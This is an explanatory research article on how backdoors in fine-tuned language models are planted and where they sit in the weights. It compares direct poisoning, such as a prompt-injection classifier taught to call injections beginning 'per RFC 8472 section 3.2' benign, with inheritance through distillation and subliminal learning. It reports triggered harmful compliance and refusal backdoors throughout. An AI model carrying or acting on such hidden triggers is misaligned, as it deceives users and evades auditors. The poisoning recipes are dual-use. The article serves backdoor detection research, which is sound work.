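# Where fine-tuned backdoors sit in a network's weights, and whether different training routes put them in the same modules

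## Backdoors, modules and the two training routes

A backdoor in a language model is a learned behaviour that appears only when a trigger is in the input. The trigger may be a rare phrase, a code word or some broader condition on the prompt. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) built a harmless backdoor that makes a model answer in French when the prompt contains a female name and in English otherwise.

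That rule has to be somewhere in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Dubiński and colleagues started from an existing model, the base model, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further on a small specialised dataset. The rule is therefore in the difference between the new weights and the old ones. But that difference can run across hundreds of matrices, and much of it may have nothing to do with names or French. Where in the difference is the rule, and would it be in the same place if the model had acquired it through a different kind of training?

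### What a layer contains

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token it keeps a running vector of a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding to the stream twice, once from an attention block and once from a feed-forward block, or MLP. Each layer therefore receives the sum of the initial vector and all earlier additions. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the final token into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

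Attention moves information between tokens. The attention block has several heads working in parallel, and its weights form four matrices. The query matrix turns the current token's vector into a query, the key matrix turns each earlier token's vector into a key, and the match between the two sets how much attention the earlier token gets. The value matrix extracts what to copy from that token, and the output matrix adds it to the current token's stream. For the French rule, a query and a key might make the last token attend to "Maria", while the value and output matrices copy to the last token the information that a female name occurred.

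The MLP works on each token separately. In the Llama and Qwen 2.5 models it has three matrices:

MLP(x) = W_down ( g(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) )

Here x is the residual stream at one token (after rescaling), g is a non-linear function and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The gate and up projections read from the stream and the down projection writes to it. Ferrando and colleagues discuss the older two-matrix MLP, in which the input matrix detects patterns and the output matrix adds a stored vector to the stream for each pattern detected. In the gated version, the gate and up projections detect patterns together, and the down projection adds the stored vectors.

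Here, a module is one of these weight matrices in one layer, such as the down projection of layer 18. Each layer has seven, so a 32-layer model has 224 modules.

### The weight change

For each module, the weight change is ΔW = W − W0, the fine-tuned matrix minus the same matrix in the base model. Full fine-tuning lets every entry of ΔW move. Many people use a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It freezes W0 and learns only a product of two thin matrices:

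W = W0 + (α/r) BA

If W0 has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small and α is a constant that sets the scale. A starts out random and B starts at zero, so ΔW is zero when training begins. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 update to it has 65,536 trainable numbers. After training, one can add the product to W0 or distribute A and B as a small separate file, called an adapter. The model's behaviour depends only on the product BA, so doubling B and halving A changes nothing, and a comparison of two adapters has to use their products rather than the individual matrices.

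LoRA also limits where a change can be. Whoever sets up the training chooses which modules to adapt, and all other matrices keep their base values. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices in their experiments. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, adapted all seven kinds of matrix. If two backdoored models both have attention-only adapters, finding both backdoors in the attention modules only reflects the choice of which modules to adapt.

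### Recognising the trigger, producing the response

A backdoored model must detect that the trigger condition holds and then do something it would not otherwise have done. These two steps can happen far apart in the network.

The clearest evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of French-English models whose developers planted a three-word Latin trigger during pretraining that switches the output from English to French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the trigger's effect through the 8-billion-parameter version with activation patching. They ran the model with the trigger intact, ran it again with noise in place of the trigger, then copied one component's output from the intact run into the noisy one to measure how much of the preference for French returned. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered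 information about the trigger into the last token's residual stream, and no single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passed through the middle layers, where patching found no MLP that contributed positively to the effect. The last layer's MLP converted the signal into French output and accounted for about 62% of the effect.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied three sizes of Gaperon and likewise found that the trigger representation forms early, in the first 7.5 to 25% of the model's depth. They also asked whether the part that produces French was new. They compared the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most when the preceding text was simply in French (or German, for a second trigger). The two sets shared three to six heads, which gives a Jaccard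 index (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 by chance. Much of the response therefore seems to rely on heads that the model already used to choose its output language.

Gaperon's triggers were learned during pretraining, which updates every weight, so a fine-tuned backdoor may not have the same layout. Fine-tuning may also have less to store. A capable base model can already write French and can probably tell a female name from a male one, so it only has to learn to connect the two. In an extreme case, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's activations on every prompt, and got behaviour that depended on whether a trigger was present. They tentatively explain that the vector shifts the queries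 to match keys that the trigger token already produces, so the base model's own attention makes the behaviour depend on the trigger. The result held only on prompts like the training ones, but it means that a model can recognise a trigger without storing a new detector for it.

Two models can therefore share one half of a backdoor and differ in the other. For example, two fine-tunes of the same base model might both write French through the same late MLP, because both inherited it, but detect names in different ways. We could then infer little about how they detect the trigger from agreement in their late layers.

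### The direct route

On the direct route, the training data contain both the trigger and the triggered response. Lelle's adapter, a typical case, was trained to classify prompts as benign or as prompt injections, which are attempts to slip hostile instructions into a model's input. Lelle added 25 injections to 546 clean training examples. Each injection began with the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and was labeled BENIGN. The trained classifier labeled every triggered injection in the test set benign, while its accuracy on unmodified prompts stayed at about 95%. The attack almost never worked with ten poisoned examples. Someone who read the training set could in principle have found the 25 poisoned examples, but the other route removes that possibility.

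### The indirect route

Here a teacher model that already has the backdoor generates training data for a student model. The data contain neither the trigger nor the triggered response. The student may train on text sampled from the teacher or on its next-token probabilities (logit distillation).

Surprisingly, a student model can acquire a teacher's trait from data unrelated in meaning to that trait. Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in a 2026 *Nature* paper. In their best-known example, the teacher has a system prompt (a standing instruction) saying that it loves owls, and it writes only sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers then names the owl as its favourite animal much more often, although its training data never mentions owls.

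The effect normally requires that teacher and student derive from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer when the bases differed, and explained this by analysing gradient steps from a shared starting point. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found none between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. More recent work has found some transfer between different bases, but much less than within the same base. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of small students and counted how many had a stronger animal preference than every control. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% did, and their median gain in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points. With a different initialisation and a different order of pretraining data, 19%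 did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap between larger models. After training on numbers from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Llama student named the cat in a few percent of its answers, while a Qwen student did so in 57 to 80%.

A shared base also makes it meaningful to ask whether a backdoor sits in the same modules in teacher and student. Both models have the same modules in the same positions with the same starting values, so one can subtract W0 from each and compare the changes. The layer 18 down projections of a Qwen and a Llama model have no particular relation to each other.

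Backdoors are harder to pass from teacher to student than a preference such as a love of owls. The preference may slightly change the teacher's outputs on every prompt, whereas a well-made backdoor barely changes them when the trigger is absent, so the student has little to learn from. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers that refused 99 to 100% of triggered requests. Students trained on the teachers' sampled text refused at most 3% of them. Logit distillation on everyday instructions raised this to as much as 85.5%, but the trigger in that case was made of words common in the distillation data, such as "name" and "many". The student therefore saw pieces of the trigger, if not the whole, so this is not a clean case of the indirect route. With number prompts, the best student reached 9%. The French rule has also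 transferred through number sequences alone, though only partially and under particular settings.

### Four meanings of "the same place"

If one model learns the French rule directly and another learns it indirectly, the claim that the rule ended up in the same place in both could mean four different things.

The claim that both training routes put a backdoor in the same modules could mean that the same modules changed. To test this, one ranks each model's modules by the size of their weight change, ΔW, and checks whether the two rankings agree. This is easy to check, but the rankings may agree for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, such as identical LoRA settings. A model fine-tuned from the same base on the same kind of task, but without a backdoor, might show the same ranking.

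It could mean that *the same directions changed* within those modules. The simplest weight change has rank one and can be written as ΔW = uvᵀ. It responds to inputs along the direction v and adds output along the direction u. Two models can change the same down projection by the same amount along unrelated pairs of directions, so changes in the same module don't imply changes along the same directions.

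Both of these claims are about the values of the weights. Showing that *the same modules are causally needed* requires an intervention, such as restoring a module to its base values in each model and checking whether the triggered response goes away. The size of a weight change is a poor guide to causal importance. In Lelle's adapter, the gate projections showed the largest growth linked to poisoning, but patching the down projections disrupted the backdoor more. Even a module that both models need might help to recognise the trigger in one and to produce the response in the other. A shared circuit is a stronger finding still, because it requires the same components to play the same causal role in both models.

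Finally, it could mean that *the same edit disables both*. Resetting every weight to its base value does this trivially, but it also removes everything else that fine-tuning taught. The claim is only interesting for an edit that spares the model's other abilities, and that condition is not always met. Kulumba and colleagues could stop the Gaperon trigger by corrupting the last token's stream at any layer, but doing so also hurt the model's general performance. This claim doesn't depend on the other three. If two backdoors changed different early modules but both relied on an unchanged late MLP to write French, an edit to that MLP might disable both.

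### What depends on the answer

Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of adapters. Lelle notes that someone who downloads one has the weights and the stated purpose, but no training data and no idea what the trigger might be. If the backdoor arrived indirectly, even the training data would be of little help, because a search for names or French text would find neither. The student's developer may not know that the backdoor is there. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) recounts that distillation was once proposed as a cure for backdoors, but attackers then built ones that survive it.

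The remaining places to look for a backdoor are the model's behaviour and its weights. Behavioural tests work best when they come close to the trigger, which the tester has to guess. Tests on weights don't require that guess, but they have to be developed on known backdoors, and the easiest way to get one is to plant it directly. Whether such a test also works on an inherited backdoor depends on how far direct planting and inheritance put backdoors in the same modules. Some repair methods rely on a similar assumption. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) aims to remove unknown backdoors by using known ones, on the premise that different backdoors run through shared critical layers.

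If both training routes change the same modules, that could be enough for an inspector to flag suspicious models, provided that clean fine-tunes look different. Repairing a model for continued use requires an edit that works on a backdoor the inspector has never seen triggered.

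## Training the models to be compared

Comparing the two routes requires at least one backdoored model from each. It also requires fine-tuned models without the backdoor, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights even when the model doesn't learn to answer Maria in French. For the French rule, a fair set might look like this, with every model starting from the same base.

| Model | Training data | What it controls for |
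|---|---|---|
| Base model | Nothing further | The zero point for weight changes and for how often French appears |
| Clean fine-tunes | The same questions, all with English answers | Changes that come from fine-tuning on this task |
| Directly trained backdoors, several seeds | Questions with French answers after female names and English answers otherwise | Differences between backdoors that come from chance |
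| Students of the backdoored models | Number sequences from each backdoored model | Nothing: these are the indirect route itself |
| Students of clean teachers | Number sequences from each clean fine-tune | Changes that come from distillation on numbers |

The seed sets the random choices in a training run, such as the starting values of the LoRA matrix A and the order of the examples. Two direct backdoors trained with different seeds will not change their modules in exactly the same way, so their agreement is the baseline for judging agreement between routes. If two direct models share 12 of their 20 most-changed modules, and a direct model and a student share 11, the student is about as close to the direct model as another direct model would be. With only one direct model, 11 out of 20 could be mistaken for evidence that the routes differ.

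Using several teachers also makes it possible to compare a student with its own teacher and with the others. If the student is closer to its own teacher, the numbers probably carried something specific to that teacher's version of the rule.

Distillation experiments often leave out students of clean teachers, which are needed as a baseline. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, distilled models whose backdoor makes them comply with harmful requests. Students of a clean teacher already gave harmful answers to about 10% of requests, and to about 20% after distillation on mathematics. Without this baseline, readers could have attributed those answers to the backdoor. Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher on GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions. A small Qwen student of that teacher, trained only on number sequences, improved from 26.3% to 29.8% on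 the benchmark. But a student of a clean teacher reached 28.3%, so more than half of the gain did not come from the teacher's training on GPQA.

The base model can't serve as the clean teacher under logit distillation. The student starts as a copy of the base, and training minimises the distance between its next-token probabilities and the teacher's. If the teacher is also the base, that distance is zero from the start, so the student's weights don't change. The clean teacher therefore has to be a fine-tuned model. Dubiński and colleagues used a similar control in a chess experiment, where they steered the main teacher to cheat and steered the control teachers with random vectors of the same strength. For the French rule, they compared each student's answers with and without female names, but list no students of clean teachers. Their comparison shows that the backdoor transferred, but not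 how much of a student's weight change came from the numbers alone.

The teacher also needs to be fine-tuned, so that it has a weight change to compare with the student's. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), most work on subliminal learning instead gives the teacher its trait with a system prompt or a steering vector. These methods leave the base model's weights unchanged, so the teacher's ΔW is zero in every module. The paper also cites a report that fine-tuned teachers pass on their traits less strongly than prompted ones.

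### The French rule through number sequences

The French rule, under which a model answers in French when the prompt contains a female name, is the closest published case to what the comparison needs. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 226 prompts with female names and French answers, 226 with male names and English answers, and 2,057 with no names and English answers. They used rank-8 LoRA on the attention projections only. They trained three teachers with different seeds and, for each, kept the checkpoint with the largest difference in the rate of French answers between female and male names. On average, the teachers answered in French on 95.5% of prompts with female names from the training set and 95.1% of prompts with new female names. They never answered in French when the prompt had a male name or no name.

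Each teacher then continued number sequences. The researchers discarded answers that the base model would have produced identically. Of the rest, they kept the half whose probability under the teacher most exceeded their probability under the base. This left about 90,000 sequences per teacher. The students started from the same base, with the same attention projections trained at the same rank, and learned to match the teacher's probabilities over the 29 tokens that can occur in a number sequence. That restriction matters because a teacher's full probabilities could contain traces of French words even where the sampled text has only digits.

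After 16 passes through the data, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names from the teachers' training data. The rate was 20.2% for female names that the teachers had not trained on and 17.3% for a new prompt template. It was 0.0% for male names and for prompts without names, in every run and at every stage of training. So the students had learned a weak version of the rule, including its condition, and applied it to names outside the teachers' training data.

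The three students differed a lot, with rates of 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8% on the teachers' names. Some of this spread comes from the way one counts. A student either answers in French or it doesn't, so a small increase in its preference for French can push many answers over the line. Dubiński and colleagues also measured the preference itself, as the margin gap:

margin gap = mean over female names of [log P(French) − log P(English)] − the same mean over male names

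Here P(French) and P(English) are the model's probabilities of answering in French and in English. Subtracting the male-name value removes any general drift towards French. The students' gaps were 10.0, 10.5 and 15.6, and their teachers' were 35.3, 41.5 and 49.5. Each student's gap was therefore between 25% and 32% of its teacher's, a much narrower range than the French rates suggest. The strongest teacher also had the strongest student, but three pairs are too few to establish a pattern.

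The backdoor also passed through sampled text, without the teacher's probabilities, but this took 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many as with them. The student first answered a female name in French after about 3.4 million training examples. The rate of such answers peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the last checkpoint. The factor of 50 doesn't isolate the effect of removing the probabilities, because this run also used a different teacher, the base model with a steering vector added in layer 10, and a different student setup, a rank-1 adapter on all modules. The run also can't be used to compare modules, because steering doesn't change the teacher's weights.

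### Where transfer fails

Most backdoors tested in distillation did not transfer to the student. De Muri and colleagues took six Llama 2 models with existing backdoors and distilled each into a clean Llama 2, using logit distillation on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. None of the students gave harmful answers to more than 5.7% of triggered requests. Five of the teachers had weak backdoors, giving harmful answers to only 10 to 37% of triggered requests, so there was little to transfer. The sixth teacher, backdoored through reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave harmful answers to 93.3% of triggered requests, but its student did so for only 2.0%.

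De Muri and colleagues attribute the failures to rare triggers, whose tokens appeared in about 1% of the Alpaca instructions. They then built triggers from several words that are common separately but rarely occur together, and some students complied with about 60% of triggered requests. This supports their explanation, but it also means that the students' training data contained the trigger's individual words.

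Mansurov and colleagues used that construction for the refusal backdoor with the 85.5% result, and they also tried three triggers that were not made of common words. Averaged over all four triggers, students trained on sampled text refused 1.72% of triggered prompts, slightly less than the base models' 2.19%. Students trained by logit distillation refused 20.47% on average.

Results for individual triggers are more informative for the indirect route. With the made-up word "BadMagic", which is unlikely to occur in ordinary questions, a Gemma-4B student trained by logit distillation refused 41.5% of triggered prompts, compared with 4.0% for the base. The student's refusal rate was 37.5 points higher with the trigger than without it. With the number 86465 as the trigger, a student trained only on number prompts refused 35.0%, compared with 5.5% for the base and 9% for the best student with the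 common-word trigger. Digits from the number may have been frequent in those prompts, so this student too could have seen pieces of the trigger.

The researchers trained the students to match the teacher's probabilities for up to a thousand of its most likely tokens at each position. For ordinary questions, these included tokens that could begin a refusal, so the students may have learned something about the triggered response from the probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues largely removed this possibility by using only the probabilities of number tokens. Most of the results also come from single training runs.

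The students refused in their own words rather than with the teachers' fixed sentence. A test for that sentence therefore scored every student at 0.0%, including the one that a judge model scored at 85.5%. When comparing backdoor strength between routes, both models should be scored by the same broad criterion, or an inherited backdoor will look absent when only the wording of the refusal has changed.

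### Students that lose the condition

Transfer can also make a triggered behaviour always on, which can't be seen from a success rate alone. In an informal experiment published as a forum post, researchers trained a Llama 3.1 8B teacher to talk about owls whenever a prompt began with "mango". They collected its answers to ordinary prompts without that word, removed those that mentioned owls or related words, and trained students on the rest. The students named the owl as their favourite animal more often than students of the base model did, whether or not the prompt included "mango". The trigger seemed to lower the rate a little.

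Such a student has acquired a general preference for owls without inheriting the backdoor's trigger recognition, so its weight changes need not include anything that detects "mango". Comparing it with its teacher could at most show whether the two models produce the owl response in the same part of the network. It would be better to compare the student with a model fine-tuned to prefer owls unconditionally.

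The experiment is small, and the teachers' backdoor probably sometimes took effect without the trigger. The filter removed 3 to 5% of the backdoored teachers' answers, compared with 1 to 2% for the control teachers, and several of the removed answers mentioned owls as though the trigger had been present. The backdoored teachers may therefore have had a weak preference for owls on ordinary prompts, and the students may have just copied that preference.

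The condition sometimes survives. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained students on a masked version of a teacher's next-token probabilities to pass on a conditional policy of agreeing with false claims. Over three seeds, the students' agreement with new false claims rose by 0.63 of the teacher's effect. On prompts without a claim, the probability of the marker Madl used to track the policy stayed at 0.06. This result and the French students suggest that a condition can survive an indirect route, at least when the student learns from probabilities.

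To tell the cases apart, one has to report how often the response appears with the trigger and how often it appears without it (the false trigger rate). The conditional gap is the first rate minus the second. An always-on student can have a high attack success rate and a gap near zero, so only students with a clear gap belong in a comparison of where backdoors are. It also helps to test near misses. The forum experiment tried eight other openings, including "banana" and "coconut", and the owl rate varied considerably between them, so the result for any one word is weak evidence on its own.

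An always-on model, such as one fine-tuned to answer every prompt in French, is still useful as an extra control. It would show which modules change when a model learns only the response. Modules that change in the backdoored models but not in this one may be involved in recognizing the trigger.

### A route with a few triggers

Some training falls between the direct and indirect routes because the student sees the trigger but is not given the triggered response. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a case of this in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer to each prompt, and the teacher gives its next-token probabilities at every position in that answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teachers had a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests, and a small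 share of the student's training prompts contained the trigger.

When 0.5% of the prompts had the trigger, the students complied with 31.7 to 71.7% of triggered requests, depending on the pair of models. At 2%, the highest rate was 89.2%. The backdoor still transferred in much the same way when Fu and colleagues removed all the students' harmful answers before the teacher scored them. A student can therefore acquire a triggered response that never appears in its training text. The transfer doesn't depend on the teacher's probabilities encouraging harmful answers that the student wrote by chance.

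They also compared four methods of distillation between two copies of Llama-3.2-3B. All four used the same starting weights, the same number of updates and about the same amount of text per update, with the trigger in 2% of the prompts. Training on the teacher's sampled answers gave a success rate of 56.7%, and training on its probabilities for those answers gave 61.7%. On-policy distillation gave 89.2%, but its false trigger rate was also higher, at 15.8%, and varied widely between runs. The teacher's sampled answers would include triggered responses, so training on them is close to the direct route. The success rates are much higher than those Mansurov and colleagues reported for sampled text, and the obvious difference is that the trigger was present in these prompts.

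Fu and colleagues also paired each triggered prompt with a version that replaced the trigger with a synonym. When they averaged the teacher's log-probabilities over each pair, removing the trigger's effect on them, the student's conditional gap fell almost to zero. When they instead kept the difference at full size but reversed its direction for half of the pairs, the gap weakened and in some settings turned negative. A student trained on these partly reversed pairs would be a demanding control for a study of weights, since its training includes the trigger and a signal of the same size but no consistent rule.

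If directly trained models and number-trained students differ in which modules change, on-policy distillation could help explain why, because it is intermediate between the two routes. If its students resemble the directly trained models, exposure to the trigger is the likely cause of the difference. If they resemble the number-trained students, learning from a teacher's probabilities is the better explanation.

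In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a narrower indirect route, in which a judge model given a trait scored the student's own attempts but wrote nothing the student read. The trait could still reach the student through the ranking of those attempts, and removing the difference in reward between judges stopped the transfer. They studied traits in general, so their results don't show whether a judge could pass on a backdoor with its condition intact.

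### Other direct routes

"Direct" also covers several kinds of training. Lelle's adapter and the French teachers learned from example answers (supervised fine-tuning). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers and a reward model trained on people's preferences scores them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check scores the answers, for example by comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution.

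Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, made backdoors with all three. Supervised fine-tuning needed the fewest poisoned examples, and RLHF gave the lowest success rates. On Qwen2.5-3B, they compared the supervised and RLVR backdoors in more detail:

| | Base | Supervised, 50 examples | Supervised, 200 examples | RLVR, 200 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on familiar kinds of request | 13.9% | 67.4% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
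| Success on unfamiliar kinds | 21.7% | 27.4% | 38.9% | 81.9% |
| Safety score without the trigger | 33.6 | 29.3 | 25.5 | 32.1 |
| General benchmarks | 45.6 | 44.5 | 42.7 | 45.5 |
| Success after the CROW defence | 13.0% | 16.0% | 23.5% | 61.0% |

The backdoors in the RLVR model and the supervised model with 50 examples are not equivalent, even though they are nearly equal in strength on familiar requests, at 68.9% and 67.4%. On unfamiliar requests they are more than 50 points apart, and CROW, a defence designed to remove backdoors, almost eliminated one backdoor and barely weakened the other.

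Guo and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning changes the model's decision policy, while supervised training creates shallower associations. Their evidence is behavioural, and it is compatible both with the two backdoors being in different modules and with the same modules having learned a broader or a narrower rule. Deciding between these explanations would require the same weight comparison as for the direct and indirect routes.

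Comparing where different training methods put a backdoor would need a separate clean control for each method. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) found internal differences between models after supervised training, direct preference optimisation (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers) and online reinforcement learning, with no backdoor involved. Without them, a comparison between a supervised backdoor and a reinforcement-learned one would pick up those differences too. The source of the training text can also affect the comparison, because a model trained on another model's writing has to learn that model's style. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) trained biased models with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and avoided this problem by deriving all the training data from the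 original, clean model.

### When the trainable modules decide the answer

The French teachers and their main students trained only attention projections, so finding the backdoor in attention in both would only confirm that setting.

The problem also affects finer comparisons, though less obviously. Suppose two fine-tunes of a 32-layer model are compared by listing the 20 most-changed modules in each. Two unrelated lists would share 1.8 modules on average if all 224 modules can change, but 3.1 if only the 128 attention matrices can. One should therefore calculate chance agreement over only the modules that could change. The French models could still show which layers changed most, and whether the query, key, value or output matrices did.

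Using different settings for the two models causes the opposite error. If all of the teacher's modules are trained and its backdoor relies heavily on the down projections, a student trained with attention-only LoRA cannot have the backdoor there. The backdoors' locations would then differ whether or not the training route had any effect.

Training both models on the same modules at the same rank, preferably on all modules, keeps the setup from deciding in advance whether the backdoors' locations agree. The ranks should match because rank limits how many directions a change can use within each module. The comparison is also best repeated under more than one setting, since a finding that holds for attention-only adapters, all-module adapters and full fine-tuning is much less likely to be an artifact of any one of them.

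The settings that make the comparison fair can leave the student with almost no backdoor to locate. When Dubiński and colleagues let teacher and student train all modules at rank 8, the student never answered more than 1.0% of prompts in French. Raising the student's rank to 32 didn't help. With rank 1 on all modules in both models, 14 of the student's 400 answers to the teacher's female names (3.5%) were in French. Similarly, a student whose teacher had learned to count letters improved by 16.8 percentage points with all modules trainable in both models, but by 32.5 points with attention only. The theory of subliminal learning may explain the dependence on rank.

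Restricting the study to settings in which transfer works could bias it towards finding agreement, because a student may acquire the backdoor only when its weights move in much the same way as the teacher's. Reporting the failed students as well would show whether agreement rises with transfer. The margin gap is useful for this because some of the weaker students that Dubiński and colleagues trained showed the rule in their probabilities without ever writing French.

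### Matching the strength of the behaviour

A teacher at 95.5% and a student at 23.5% are hard to compare, even with identical adapters. The teacher may have larger changes in some modules simply because its backdoor is stronger. One solution is to save many checkpoints during direct training and pick one whose margin gap equals the student's. But a half-trained direct model may later change how it stores what it is learning. Comparing the two routes at several strengths would show whether their agreement depends on the checkpoint.

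The match should also cover more than one test, as Guo and colleagues' results show. For the French rule, the match could require similar margin gaps for the teacher's names, for new names and for a new template. If two models have similar gaps only for the teacher's names, they have probably learned different conditions, and a difference in their weights might reflect that instead of the training route.

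Models with equally strong backdoors can still differ in how long they trained. The French teachers reached their final checkpoints in fewer than 1,000 updates, going by the size of their dataset and the 32 examples per update. The students made about 45,000. Much of a student's weight change could therefore come from learning the statistics of number sequences. Cutting the student's training to the teacher's length would probably leave it without a backdoor, so the number of updates has to differ between the routes. Comparison with students of clean teachers can correct for this if those students make as many updates on data that went through the same filter.

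Full fine-tuning removes the need to choose in advance which modules may change. Mansurov and colleagues updated all weights in both teachers and students, and several backdoors transferred through logit distillation on ordinary questions, with a clear gap between behaviour with and without the trigger. A study of those models could therefore compare all modules. It would need more seeds, students of clean teachers that have also learned a harmless task, and a check that the distillation data contained neither pieces of the trigger nor refusals. Removing those clues might well weaken the transfer again.

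## Measuring which modules changed

To find which modules a fine-tune changed, one computes each module's weight change ΔW, corrects it for matrix size, and ranks the modules by the difference between this value and the same module's value in clean fine-tunes. The largest matrices tend to rank highest if the change isn't corrected for size, and a ranking made without the clean fine-tunes mostly shows which modules change in any fine-tune of that base model.

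### Forming the weight change

Comparisons of LoRA adapters use the scaled product (α/r)BA rather than A and B separately, because (BR)(R⁻¹A) = BA for any invertible r × r matrix R, so two adapters can have very different A matrices and identical weight changes. Conversely, two adapters trained with the same seed start from the same random A, so their A matrices may still look alike after they have learned different things. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, treat the scaled product as the update and decompose only that.

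The scale applied to BA also needs checking, because adapters follow two conventions, α/r and α/√r (*The Intruder Threshold*, 2026). The prompt-injection adapters that Lelle trained have α = r = 16, for which the first convention multiplies BA by 1 and the second by 4.

### Correcting for matrix size

The usual measure of a matrix's size is its Frobenius norm, ‖ΔW‖_F, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A larger matrix has a larger norm even if each entry moved by the same amount. Lelle therefore used a dimension-normalised version:

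‖ΔW‖_F / √(in · out)

Here "in" and "out" are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the matrix. Their product is the number of entries, so the result is the root-mean-square change per entry.

In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the down projection has 8,960 inputs and 1,536 outputs, and the key projection has 1,536 inputs and 256 outputs. In the clean adapters, both had a normalised change of about 1.64 × 10⁻⁴. Their raw norms are very different:

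- Down projection: 1.64 × 10⁻⁴ × √(8,960 × 1,536) ≈ 0.61
- Key projection: 1.64 × 10⁻⁴ × √(1,536 × 256) ≈ 0.10

The down projection has 35 times as many entries, and √35 is about 5.9, so size alone accounts for the sixfold gap. The next table extends this comparison to all seven kinds of matrix, with Lelle's clean averages over all layers and the raw norms calculated from them.

| Projection | Inputs × outputs | Normalised change (× 10⁻⁴) | Raw norm |
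|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1,536 × 8,960 | 2.85 | 1.06 |
| Up | 1,536 × 8,960 | 2.22 | 0.82 |
| Output | 1,536 × 1,536 | 1.80 | 0.28 |
| Value | 1,536 × 256 | 1.71 | 0.11 |
| Down | 8,960 × 1,536 | 1.65 | 0.61 |
| Query | 1,536 × 1,536 | 1.64 | 0.25 |
| Key | 1,536 × 256 | 1.64 | 0.10 |

The three MLP projections changed most by raw norm. After normalising, the gate and up projections still rank highest, but the down projection drops to fifth.

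The normalised norm measures how far a typical entry moved, not how much the module's output changed. Each output of the down projection is a sum over 8,960 inputs, so small changes to its entries can add up to more than the same changes in a key projection with 1,536 inputs. Comparing the same projection across layers avoids this problem because those matrices have the same shape.

### What poisoning adds

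The adapters in that table have no backdoor. When Lelle's poisoned adapters are averaged in the same way, the seven projections rank in essentially the same order, with the gate projection first and the up projection second. The modules that changed most could therefore be the same in two backdoored models simply because both models learned the same task.

To isolate the backdoor's contribution, Lelle calculated how much larger the average normalised change was in poisoned adapters than in clean ones. The main comparison, at rank 16 on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, used 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones. The other columns come from smaller groups, and the 7B column covers adapters trained on at least 15 poisoned examples.

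| Projection | Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | Qwen 7B, rank 16 | Llama 3.2 1B, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | +2.91% | +4.55% | +2.59% | +0.77% | +4.11% |
| Up | +2.61% | +3.24% | +1.63% | +1.61% | +2.76% |
| Down | +1.87% | +2.47% | +1.50% | +0.86% | −1.23% |
| Output | +1.40% | +1.89% | +2.11% | +1.06% | +0.99% |
| Key | +1.14% | +1.42% | +1.49% | +0.13% | +1.61% |
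| Query | +0.87% | +2.16% | +1.79% | +0.42% | +1.47% |
| Value | +0.40% | +0.03% | +2.03% | +0.64% | +0.67% |

In the main comparison, every MLP projection grew more than every attention projection. The percentages look tiny, but they probably understate how much of the weight change belongs to the backdoor. Call the part that serves the ordinary task C and the part that serves the backdoor D. If the two are at right angles, as unrelated changes in a large matrix roughly are, their squared norms add:

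‖C + D‖² = ‖C‖² + ‖D‖²

Growth of 2.91% in the gate projections would then mean that D is about 24% as large as C, and growth of 0.40% in the value projections would mean that D is about 9% as large. If the backdoor instead reuses directions that the task already changed, the same growth implies a smaller D.

The evidence is uneven for Lelle's conclusion that the backdoor's weight changes are concentrated in the MLP in all these settings. At rank 32, the output, value and query projections grew more than the up and down projections, and average growth was almost the same for MLP and attention (1.91% and 1.86%). In Llama, the down projection shrank. Both columns come from comparing only three poisoned adapters with three clean ones. On Qwen 1.5B, the gate projection grew the most at all three ranks, so its position there doesn't seem to depend on the rank.

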